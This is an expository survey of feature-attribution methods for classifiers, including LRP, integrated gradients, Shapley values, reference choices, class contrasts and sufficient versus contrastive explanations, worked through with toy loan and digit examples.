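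The remainder is zero when the model is a weighted sum. Otherwise, for methods that react only moderately to small changes in the model, the remainder has an upper bound that grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. For an image of 150,000 numbers, the formula multiplies the greatest curvature by 75,000, so the curvature must be tiny for the bound to be useful. ReLU networks have corners, where the slope jumps. The paper proposes smoothing the corners and then reducing the smoothing step by step, but as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at a corner grows without limit, and so does the bound. The theorem helps explain why methods with quite different derivations so often agree, but it shows less about how far they can diverge on a real image classifier.

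The theorem does not cover the positive-only rule because the rule violates linearity. For the model x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1), with zeros as the reference, the three conditions require contributions of +2 and −1, but the positive-only rule gives +1 and 0.

### The same heatmap for every class

Dropping the negative terms often makes heatmaps cleaner, but it can also make them nearly the same for different classes. Gu and colleagues applied LRP to three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using the positive-only rule in all but the first layer. For each photograph, they made heatmaps for the three highest-scoring classes and one more for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The heatmaps were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "elephant" both highlighted both animals.

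A heatmap that stays the same when the class changes from "zebra" to "elephant" cannot show what speaks for "zebra". At best, it shows which parts of the image the network reacted to at all. This objection is stronger than the disagreement over x₂. A person could reasonably choose not to count x₂'s effect on h₁, but nobody who asks what speaks for "zebra" wants an answer that would fit "elephant" equally well.

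In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) traced the problem to repeated averaging. In the small network, the positive-only rule would give x₁ all the credit for a class that relied on h₁ alone, and two thirds of the credit for a class that relied on h₂ alone. For any class that relies on both, x₁'s share falls between the two.

Suppose the network has another layer above these units. One of its units passes 70% of its credit to h₁ and 30% to h₂, and another passes 40% and 60%. Then x₁ gets 90% of the first unit's credit and 80% of the second's. The extra layer has narrowed the possible range from 67%–100% to 80%–90%. Each further layer averages these averages. After enough layers, every class gets nearly the same division of credit, and the class can only change the overall strength of the heatmap or flip its sign. Negative credit can prevent this, because subtraction can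 push a share outside the earlier range.

Sixt and colleagues proved that the heatmaps converge in this way under certain conditions on the layers, which fully connected layers meet. In layers whose units see only small patches of the image, the convergence can be slower or stay local. They tested the idea on a small network and on two large classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images each:

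- They compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, from the last layer backwards. The heatmaps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after the randomisation had reached layers well below the output.
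- They started the backward pass from two sets of random credits and measured how closely the results lined up. For every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, the alignment reached at least 0.99 out of 1 in at least some networks.

The methods that failed include deep Taylor decomposition and the common setting α = 2, β = 1. Larger values such as α = 5, β = 4 reduced the convergence in VGG-16, but much of it remained in ResNet-50. Settings large enough to avoid convergence gave noisy heatmaps. DeepLIFT passed because it lets positive and negative credit influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

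The pattern of active units is the same whichever class one asks about, but it does not by itself make the heatmaps alike. Gu and colleagues had explained the similarity by this pattern. Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation, and the small network supports them. If a second class has the score g = h₁ + 2h₂ = 7, the same units are active for f and g, but under the basic rule x₂ contributes −1 to f and +1 to g.

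Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers took so long to notice. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so it is easy to blame a strange one on the network. Standard test images also usually contain a single kind of object, so a method that highlights whatever is in the foreground will look right. The flaw may be harmless for some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for instance, small local features can predict the disease without much conflicting evidence elsewhere in the scan.

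*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) aims to explain why these methods produce heatmaps that look sensible and agree with the results of covering parts of the image, yet barely change when the weights are random. It treats filtering out negative credit as the core that the methods share.

### Contrastive LRP, mixed rules and transformers

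Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP as a remedy. It computes a heatmap for the class and another for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive differences. One version builds the opposite of "zebra" by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes, and another does so by reversing the signs of the weights that lead to the zebra score.

In the small network, the positive-only contributions to f are 4 and 1. If g is the only other class and also has a score of 5, its contributions are about 3.57 and 1.43. Subtracting g's contributions from f's leaves 0.43 for x₁ and no positive contribution for x₂. This shows what speaks for f rather than g, which is a narrower question than what speaks for f.

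On photographs with several animals, contrastive LRP highlighted the zebra for "zebra" and the elephant for "elephant". Gu and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring spot in each heatmap with a 9 × 9 patch of average pixels and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. In AlexNet, it fell by 0.16 on average with LRP and by 0.20 to 0.21 with the contrastive versions. In VGG16, the difference was smaller, with a drop of 0.37 for LRP and 0.38 to 0.39 for the contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation, which Gu and colleagues say cannot separate classes, caused the largest drop in VGG16, 0.45. The patch test therefore gives little support to the claim that contrastive heatmaps are more specific to the class. The zebra and elephant photographs are better evidence, though Gu and colleagues concede that classes which resemble each other still get similar heatmaps.

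Sixt and colleagues find this remedy unsatisfactory because the two heatmaps have already converged before contrastive LRP subtracts one from the other, so only a tiny difference remains. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the total difference was about 0.0004, with each heatmap scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Other researchers mix the rules, using the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and the rule with separate positive and negative terms in the layers below. This helps in VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. Its heatmaps change when the weights become random, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole regions get stronger or weaker, while the fine detail within them stays the same because the lower layers still converge. So a mixed heatmap might correctly show that the zebra matters more than the elephant for "zebra" and still be unreliable about whether the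 stripes or the outline mattered. In ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem even at the level of whole regions.

LRP's original rules are for weighted sums, but transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also multiply computed quantities by each other. For a model f = a × b, the slope for a is b, so gradient times input assigns the whole product to a. It does the same for b, so the contributions add up to twice the score. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's contributions can also fail to add up to the correct total when a network multiplies features.

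Some later versions of LRP for transformers deal with this by dividing the credit for a product between its factors. Others treat the attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the other words, as fixed numbers, so that only a weighted sum remains. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took their coefficients from a version for transformers.

The convergence proof covers only rules that never pass on negative credit, so it leaves open whether versions that keep the signs fail in the same way. A user can easily check a particular model by computing the contributions to a second, quite different class and seeing whether they change.

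## Compared with which input, and with which other class?

In the loan model, income contributed +4, which is its weight times its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this formula implicitly compares the value with zero. The loan table therefore compares the approved applicant with someone who has no income, no debt, no time in a job and no missed payments. That person would score −2, and the contributions add up to 3.5, the difference between that score and the applicant's 1.5.

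This is a strange person to compare her with, because zero is the worst possible income but the best possible number of missed payments. LRP also explains the score relative to a reference point, which Samek and colleagues describe as a neutral state where the score is zero.

### An average applicant as the reference

Researchers call the input on the other side of the comparison the reference input, or baseline. For a weighted sum, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, define the contribution as

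weight × (value − reference value)

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 1, four years in the job and one missed payment. The average applicant's score is 3 − 3 + 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, so the approved applicant's score is 5.5 higher.

| Feature | Weight | Approved applicant | Average applicant | Contribution measured from zero | Contribution measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
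| Income | +1 | 4 | 3 | +4 | +1 |
| Debt | −3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Years in job | +0.5 | 5 | 4 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Missed payments | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +4 |

The clean payment record has gone from no evidence to the strongest evidence for approval. The applicant's debt no longer counts as evidence because it is average. The model, the applicant and the score are the same in both columns.

Using the average *approved* applicant as the reference gives a third answer. If that applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 1, six years in the job and no missed payments, their score is 3. The contributions are then −1 for income, −0.5 for years in the job and 0 for the rest. These explain why she scored lower than the average approved applicant, which is a sensible thing to ask but not what she would mean by "why was I approved?".

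Another weakness of measuring from zero is that the meaning of zero depends on how the data were coded. The lender could replace missed payments with the number of payments made on time in the past year. With a weight of +4 and a constant of −50, every applicant would get the same score as before. But the clean record would now contribute 4 × 12 = +48 when measured from zero. Measured against the average applicant, who made 11 payments on time, it would still contribute +4.

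Chen and colleagues give a similar example with gender. Being male contributes 0 or −10 to the same prediction, depending on whether the data code men as 0 or 1. If the reference is made of averages, the contribution is the same under either coding. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the problem in images of handwritten digits. When the pixel values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, zero no longer meant black, so contributions measured from zero changed, while those measured from a black image stayed the same.

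### Integrated gradients

In a deep network, the weights in Butler and colleagues' formula have no single counterpart, since the slopes vary from input to input. Integrated gradients uses the average slope on the way from the reference to the input:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x is the input, x′ is the reference, and t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the straight line from x′ to x. The slopes along the line account for every change in the score, so the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

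Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to add up the contributions, compare the sum with the difference in scores, and use more points if the two don't match.

For the credit customer with x₂ = 0.9, the contribution of x₂ depends on the reference. This customer is just under the limit, where the slope for x₂ is zero. One possible reference is a customer with the same x₁ who is over the limit at x₂ = 1.2 and scores 0. Between 1.2 and 0.9, the slope is −10 for the first two thirds of the distance and zero for the rest, an average of −6.67. Multiplied by the change of −0.3, this gives x₂ a contribution of +2, so staying under the limit accounts for the whole difference in score between the two customers. If the reference is instead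 a customer at x₂ = 0.5, x₂ contributes nothing.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference. They want the reference to have a score near zero and to carry no signal. A low score isn't enough, since someone could invisibly alter a photograph of a microscope until "elephant" scored zero. With that photograph as the reference, the contributions would partly reflect the alteration.

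But black pixels can be evidence for a class. The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its reference, so with a black reference, a black pixel always contributes zero. If a photograph showed a black car in front of a white wall, the method would attribute the "car" score entirely to the wall. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. Chen and colleagues doubt that every problem has a neutral input, which is one reason researchers often average over many references.

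### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Suppose a firm knows what profit it would make with any group of its employees at work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the rise in profit on arrival. An employee's Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. In the usual notation, with d players and a profit v(S) for each group S,

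φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. To explain a classifier, researchers treat the features as players and the score as the profit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized this approach under the name SHAP.

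The simplest way to define v(S) is to keep the features in S at their actual values and set the others to their reference values. The order in which features are added makes no difference in a weighted sum, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both reproduce the loan table. In other models, the two methods can disagree even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). A bank might use such a function to lend the smaller of the amount the customer's income supports and the amount her house covers.

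On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), income is always the smaller amount, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Income set the amount of the loan, but the loan would also have been impossible without the house.

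Supporters of Shapley values often stress that only these values meet certain reasonable conditions, for instance that interchangeable features get equal credit and that a feature without any effect gets none. There is a similar uniqueness claim for integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove four new uniqueness results after noting that other researchers found counterexamples to the original one. These theorems help in choosing a rule for dividing the credit, but they do not determine the reference or what v(S) should be.

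### What an absent feature looks like

A firm can send an employee home, but a classifier needs a value for every feature. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by moving all the features together and never removing one alone. Shapley values require a decision about what to put in place of the absent features:

- **One reference input.** The absent features take its values. The contributions explain why the score differs from that input's score.
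- **The marginal version.** The absent features take values from many inputs in the data, regardless of the features that are present, and v(S) is the average score. The contributions explain the difference from the average score. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the result equals the average of the contributions against each single reference. For a weighted sum, comparing once with the average input gives the same answer.
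- **The conditional version.** The absent features take values only from inputs that share the values of the present ones. The contributions show how far each feature's value shifts the score one would expect.

The marginal and conditional versions can differ a great deal when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's score is −4 times the number of missed payments. Half the applicants have one missed payment and a reminder letter on file, and the other half have neither. The score doesn't depend on the letters. An applicant with a clean record scores 0, and the average is −2, so there are 2 points to divide between the two features.

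In the marginal version, the missed payments get both points and the letter gets none. In the conditional version, the absence of a letter implies that there was no missed payment, so knowing either feature alone raises the expected score to 0. Whichever feature is added first gets both points, so each gets 1 on average, even though the score doesn't depend on the letter.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examined a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional version of the Shapley value also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking for a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They also describe a case where nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact values. The first feature added then identifies the patient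 and gets all the credit, so when credit is averaged over every order of adding features, each feature gets the same amount, whatever the model does.

The marginal version also has a drawback, because computing v(S) with it requires scoring applicants with a missed payment and no letter, and no such applicants exist. A model's output for impossible inputs may be arbitrary, since it was never trained on them. Researchers disagree about which version should be standard. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tables of data, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. The conditional version, however, requires estimating a distribution that is usually unknown.

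The marginal version seems better for finding what in the input speaks for the class the model gave it, because it assigns zero to features the model doesn't use. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what they can learn about the score from each fact about the applicant.

The names add to the confusion because "interventional" has two meanings. Many papers use it for the marginal version, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for filling in the absent features according to what causes what in the data. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) bring causes into integrated gradients in a related way in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. If one gene regulates another and the model uses only the second, their method also credits the first. They want this because they are looking for the genes that drive a process, but someone checking the model would want to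 know that the first gene's credit is indirect.

### What an author should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive method depends on choices that users rarely see, and they sort these choices into five kinds. The average-applicant calculation needs only two or three of the five.

| Choice | Question it settles | In the average-applicant calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does an absent feature look like? | It takes the average applicant's value |
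| Reference | Compared with what? | Income 3, debt 1, years 4, missed payments 1 |
| Path | Along what route from the reference? | Any route gives the same result, because the model is a weighted sum |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Not needed |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the layers? | Not needed |

Their ten-item reporting checklist covers these choices and more practical details. Authors should say which output they explain, such as a class score or a probability, and what counts as one feature, such as a pixel, a word or a region. They should also say whether they dropped the signs before drawing a heatmap, and how many steps or samples they used.

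Sarpong and Commey accept that contributions depend on the reference. They consider this a defect only when authors fail to name the reference or present their contributions as the only correct ones. For the loan, one sentence would be enough to name it: "Compared with our average applicant, your clean payment record raised your score the most."

### Is a contribution the effect of one large change?

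Given a reference input x′, the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). This difference is also how far the score would move if every feature took its reference value at once. One could therefore argue that such a decomposition is an answer to the question about change, but only for this one large joint change.

The claim is correct for the total, and also for each feature of a weighted sum. If the approved applicant had the average applicant's one missed payment, her score would fall by 4, which is the contribution of her clean record.

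When features interact, an individual feature's attribution can differ from the change in score when that feature is set to its reference value. Sarpong and Commey use the product f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature ½, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 1. The ½ is an average of two effects, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 1 if x₂ is still 1 and by 0 if x₂ is already 0. Sarpong and Commey write that marginal Shapley values give the change in the prediction if one forced a feature to its reference value, which their own example shows is too simple.

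The bank's lending rule gives a larger mismatch. Integrated gradients credits the house with nothing, yet without the house there would be no loan.

Contributions alone cannot show whether features interact. At (1, 1), the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives each feature ½, as the product x₁x₂ does, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the average by ½ and the product by 1. To tell such cases apart, Butler and colleagues apply integrated gradients again, this time to the contributions, which gives a number for every pair of features. For the average, the pair x₁ and x₂ gets 0. For the product, it gets ¼ in each order, and each feature gets ¼ on its own. In a model of house prices in Taipei, this method suggested that the distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and the latitude acted jointly.

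The claim also leaves out a difference in how the comparison input is chosen. Whoever computes a decomposition picks the reference input in advance, but a person who asks what would change a decision usually has no particular input in mind and wants the nearest one that gets a different decision. Changing the approved applicant into the average one would give her a score of −4 and lose her the loan. A single missed payment would also lose her the loan, but the contributions do not show that this is the smallest change that would.

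A decomposition with a reference describes one joint change in the features and a rule for dividing its effect among them. Facts about change determine the total effect but not how to divide it, and someone who asks which features speak for the class wants to know the division.

### A "3" compared with a "9"

A classifier with many classes has a score for each, so one class can also be compared with another. In Samek and colleagues' image of a handwritten "3", the missing stroke on the left is evidence for "3" and against other digits. A "9" would have a stroke there to close its loop, so the gap is evidence against "9".

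A toy classifier for these two digits can put numbers on this. It looks at the amount of ink in the gap, from 0 to 1:

score for "3" = 4 − 3 × ink

score for "9" = 1 + 5 × ink

The image has no ink there, so "3" wins by 4 to 1. A missing stroke can only count as evidence if the reference has some of that stroke. The gap contributes nothing to either score when the reference is a blank image, which has no ink there either. If the reference is an average digit with 0.4 ink there, the gap contributes −3 × (0 − 0.4) = +1.2 to "3" and 5 × (0 − 0.4) = −2 to "9".

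It might seem that +1.2 is what the gap contributes to the decision for "3". But a single class score isn't a safe basis for this. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) / sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes j

If every score rises by the same amount, every term in this fraction grows by the same factor and the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the amount can even depend on the image, so adding any one function of the input to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, it changes the slopes of the individual scores and the contributions.

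| Version of the classifier | Gap's contribution to "3" | Gap's contribution to "9" | Gap's contribution to "3" minus "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.2 | −2 | +3.2 |
| With 3 × ink added to both scores | 0 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| With 5 × ink subtracted from both scores | +3.2 | 0 | +3.2 |

These three classifiers behave identically. Judged by the individual scores, however, the gap is some evidence for "3" in one classifier, none in another and a great deal in the third. The difference between the scores is the same in all three, because anything added to both scores cancels out.

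*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a large image classifier. Altering the model in a way that left all its probabilities unchanged strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from the class scores, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. A company could in principle use such an alteration to make its model's heatmaps look better without changing any of its decisions.

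Probabilities avoid the problem but level off. In the toy classifier, the slope of p, the probability of "3", is the slope of the difference multiplied by p(1 − p). When p is 0.95, this factor is about 0.05, and it approaches zero as the classifier becomes more certain.

Srinivas and Fleuret asked why heatmaps from ordinary networks look sensible if the slopes of class scores can be arbitrary. They suggest that training makes each class's score resemble a measure of how typical an image is of that class. In their experiments, strengthening this resemblance made the slopes more structured and explanatory, and weakening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a heatmap for "3" may partly show what makes the image look like a typical "3", including parts that would suit an "8" equally well.

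In the small network with the classes f = 2h₁ + h₂ and g = h₁ + 2h₂, with zeros as the reference, x₁ contributes +6 to f and x₂ contributes −1, so x₁ is by far the strongest evidence for f. But x₁ also contributes +6 to g, so it contributes nothing to the difference f − g and doesn't help distinguish the two classes. x₂ contributes −2 to that difference.

For integrated gradients and Shapley values, subtracting one class's contributions from the other's gives the contributions to the difference between the two classes' scores. This does not work for LRP's positive-only rule, because its contributions for a sum of models need not equal the sum of its contributions for each model.

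### Weight of evidence

The difference between two class scores has a meaning of its own. Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

log(probability of A / probability of B) = f_A − f_B

This is the log-odds of A against B. The statistician I. J. Good used log-odds to define the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

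weight of evidence for A over B = log(probability of the observation if A / probability of the observation if B)

By Bayes' rule, this equals the log-odds after the observation minus the log-odds before it. Suppose 90% of handwritten threes and 5% of nines have no ink in the gap. An empty gap is 18 times as likely in a three as in a nine, so its weight of evidence is log 18, or about 2.89. If nines are twice as common as threes, the log-odds for "3" rise from −0.69 to 2.20, or odds of 9 to 1.

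This definition makes both comparisons explicit, since it names the other class and starts from what one would believe without the observation. Weights from several features add up if the features are independent within each class. Otherwise each weight depends on what one already knows. If two neighbouring pixels are always both empty or both inked, the first one observed has a weight of 2.89 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, would give each pixel about 1.45.

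Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues built an explanation method on this idea in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) and adapted it to problems with many classes and features. In their study, machine learning practitioners could use the explanations, but some struggled with the probability of each class before any evidence.

### Why one word and not another

The comparison matters even more for language models, because they choose each next word from tens of thousands of candidates. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might continue with "are". Most of what supports "are", such as the need for a verb at this point, supports "is" just as much. The plural "keys" should stand out in an explanation of why the model chose "are" over "is", but it hardly matters in explaining why the model chose "are" over "rusted".

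In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig explained the difference between a model's outputs for two candidate words. They adapted existing methods to do this, including gradients and gradient times input. The resulting explanations agreed better with rules of grammar than explanations of a single word did, and they helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

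## How are sufficient reasons related to changes that alter the class?

Contributions divide up a score, or a difference between two scores. Researchers with a background in logic start from the class instead. They ask which features guarantee the class, whatever values the others take, and which can alter it if they change. The complete list of answers to either question is enough to work out the complete list for the other.

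### Guaranteeing a class and altering it

Write κ(x) for the class that a model gives to an input x, and suppose the input to be explained is v, with class c. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, state both ideas as short formulas. A set X of features is sufficient for the class if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set with nothing to spare, so dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A set Y of features can alter the class if

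there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the class, with no superfluous features. It is not necessarily the smallest such set. Likewise, the same input can have one sufficient reason with two features and another with ten, as long as neither contains a superfluous feature.

According to *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025), sufficient reasons are also called "abductive explanations" and "PI-explanations", and contrastive explanations are also called "counterfactual explanations" and "necessary reasons".

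### Two rules with the same contributions

Consider two models with two features, A and B, which can each be 0 or 1. One model gives the positive class if both features are 1, and the other if at least one of them is. Both models give the input (1, 1) the positive class.

| Rule | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Shapley values of A and B, measured from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} | {A} and {B} | ½ and ½ |
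| A or B | {A} and {B} | {A, B} | ½ and ½ |

Under "A and B", holding A at 1 does not guarantee the class, because B could still become 0. The only sufficient reason is therefore both features together, and changing either one changes the class. Under "A or B", each feature alone guarantees the class, so the class changes only if both features change.

The Shapley values are the same for both rules. Under "and", the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second feature is added, and under "or" it rises when the first is added, so each feature gets half the credit either way. This explains why SHAP gave the loan amount and the income 0.5 each for both Lending Club lenders. The more lenient lender's refusal depended on both values, like "A and B", so the applicant had to change only one of them. With the stricter lender, the applicant had to change both because either value was enough for a refusal,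 like "A or B".

### How one list determines the other

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, for models that can be written as logical formulas, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each. They built on a result from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems.

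A set of features held at their values is sufficient for the class exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it does, the free features never contain a whole contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the class. If it misses a contrastive explanation entirely, all of that explanation's features are free, and some change to them alters the class. A sufficient set is minimal when removing any feature would leave it with none from some contrastive explanation.

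Both rules in the table fit this. For "A and B", a set that hits both {A} and {B} must contain both features, which gives {A, B}. For "A or B", the only set to hit is {A, B}, and either feature alone hits it.

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model that mixes the two patterns. It gives class 1 when

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

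With all three features at 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 alters the class, and so does setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0, but setting only one of those two to 0 leaves the sum at 0.5 and the class unchanged. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and their minimal hitting sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, are the sufficient reasons. x₁ has four times the weight of each of the others and can alter the class alone, but it cannot guarantee the class alone. It belongs to both sufficient reasons because, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, the features that can alter the class alone are exactly those that occur in every sufficient reason.

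The theorem relates complete lists, so a single answer to one question may not determine the answer to the other. Suppose a bank tells a customer only that A was a sufficient reason for its decision. If the bank's rule is simply "A", changing A will alter the decision, but if the rule is "A or B" and B is also 1, changing only A will not.

The theorem also applies only when a change may lead to any other class. Someone who asks why a digit is a "3" and not a "9" wants changes that lead to "9", not "8". Ignatiev and colleagues can adapt their search to a chosen class, but the duality then no longer applies. Geibinger and colleagues look for answers that explain both classes and separate what they share from what differs. For example, if the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" would belong to the shared part, if it appeared at all. They show that several versions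 of this problem are complete for a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

### Sufficient reasons for the loan

In the loan model, the approved applicant had an income of 4, a debt of 1, five years in her job, no missed payments and a score of 1.5. If incomes can range from 0 to 10, debts from 0 to 5, years from 0 to 40 and missed payments from 0 to 12, changing any one feature can lead to a refusal. Her score would be −2.5 with no income, −10.5 with a debt of 5, −1 with no time in the job, and −2.5 with one missed payment. Each feature is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, so the only sufficient reason consists of all four features. That reason is correct, but it doesn't help her much because it includes everything on her form.

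Huang and Marques-Silva run into the same problem in one of their examples. They suggest considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the actual one, and prove the duality still holds. Suppose the changes to the applicant's features may add up to at most 1. Changes to income and years in the job can then lower her score only to 0.5, which is still an approval. A debt of 2 or a missed payment would lose her the loan, so the only sufficient reason is now {debt, missed payments}.

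This set leaves out her income, which contributed +4 measured from zero, and includes her debt, which contributed −3. A debt of 1 hardly supports approval, but it is part of the sufficient reason because a higher debt would have led to a refusal. The literature describes sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?", but they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, or by how much. They show which values someone would have to hold fixed to keep the decision from changing. In this example, the sufficient reason contains the two features with the highest sensitivities, and like the sensitivities, it depends on the units.

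### What the lists cost to compute

Huang and Marques-Silva can compute a sufficient reason within a distance limit using any suitable tool that searches for adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs in another class. The procedure starts with every feature held at its value and frees them one at a time. If the tool then finds an adversarial example, the procedure holds the latest feature again. For the loan, it would free income, hold debt, free years in the job and hold missed payments. If there are several sufficient reasons, the order determines which one the procedure finds. Under "A or B", freeing A first gives {B}, and freeing B first gives {A}.

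This takes one search per feature, so an image of 150,000 numbers would need 150,000 searches. Each search must also be exhaustive, because failing to find an alteration doesn't prove that none exists. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, earlier logical methods could handle networks with only a few tens of ReLU units. The amount of computation their own procedure needs depends on the tools for testing robustness, which have improved quickly, but they describe their experiments as preliminary.

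The complete list of sufficient reasons for a decision can be enormous even when the complete list of contrastive explanations is short. Suppose a model requires at least one feature from each of 20 pairs, and all 40 features are present. There are 20 contrastive explanations, one per pair. A sufficient reason picks one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, more than a million.

The lists can be manageable for ordinary tables of data. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for models made of 50 small decision trees per class, on six data sets that included income, lending and criminal reoffending. This took between a fraction of a second and a couple of seconds per input on average. The contrastive explanations were more numerous but smaller, and many had only one feature. The researchers suggest that users may prefer them for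 this reason.

Even an incomplete list of contrastive explanations can reveal a flaw in a model. Another experiment used a model trained to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. SHAP highlighted some pixels at the edge of the image, which seemed odd because the digits are in the middle. The list of contrastive explanations showed that changing just one of these pixels could alter the class. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the model was using them to recognise fakes.

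They then compared the two methods on 100 images. For each image, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 on average, and the same number of SHAP's top pixels. About 40% of the pixels were the same, whereas two random selections of that size from 784 pixels would share about 8%. The methods therefore agree more than chance would predict, but most of SHAP's top pixels were not in the small contrastive explanations.

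### Searching for a nearby input

A contrastive explanation names features but not their new values. A counterfactual explanation supplies the values too, because it is a complete input in another class. The best-known way to find one comes from Wachter and colleagues (2017). In the form that Mothilal and Tan give, it looks for the input c that minimises

loss(f(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x)

Here x is the actual input and y is the desired outcome. The first term penalises missing that outcome, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them.

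The applicant with one missed payment has a score of −2.5, and the search may change only her debt. If the loss is the squared difference from a score of 0, and λ is 0.5, the best reduction in debt is about 0.81. This leaves her score at −0.08, which is still a refusal. Close to the threshold, reducing the debt further lowers the loss by less than it raises the distance penalty. If the target score is 0.1 instead, the best reduction is 0.84 and she gets the loan. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to check that its result is in the other class.

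The choice of distance also determines how many features change. For the approved applicant, the shortest step to the threshold in ordinary geometric distance was 0.29 long and changed all four features slightly, although changing any one of them would be enough. The features that a counterfactual explanation changes can always alter the class together, but some of them may not have needed to change. A distance that counts the changed features avoids this. A method called DiCE gives users a choice by returning several counterfactuals at once and favoring ones that differ from each other. All these searches examine only the classifier, so they cannot show whether paying off the debt would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

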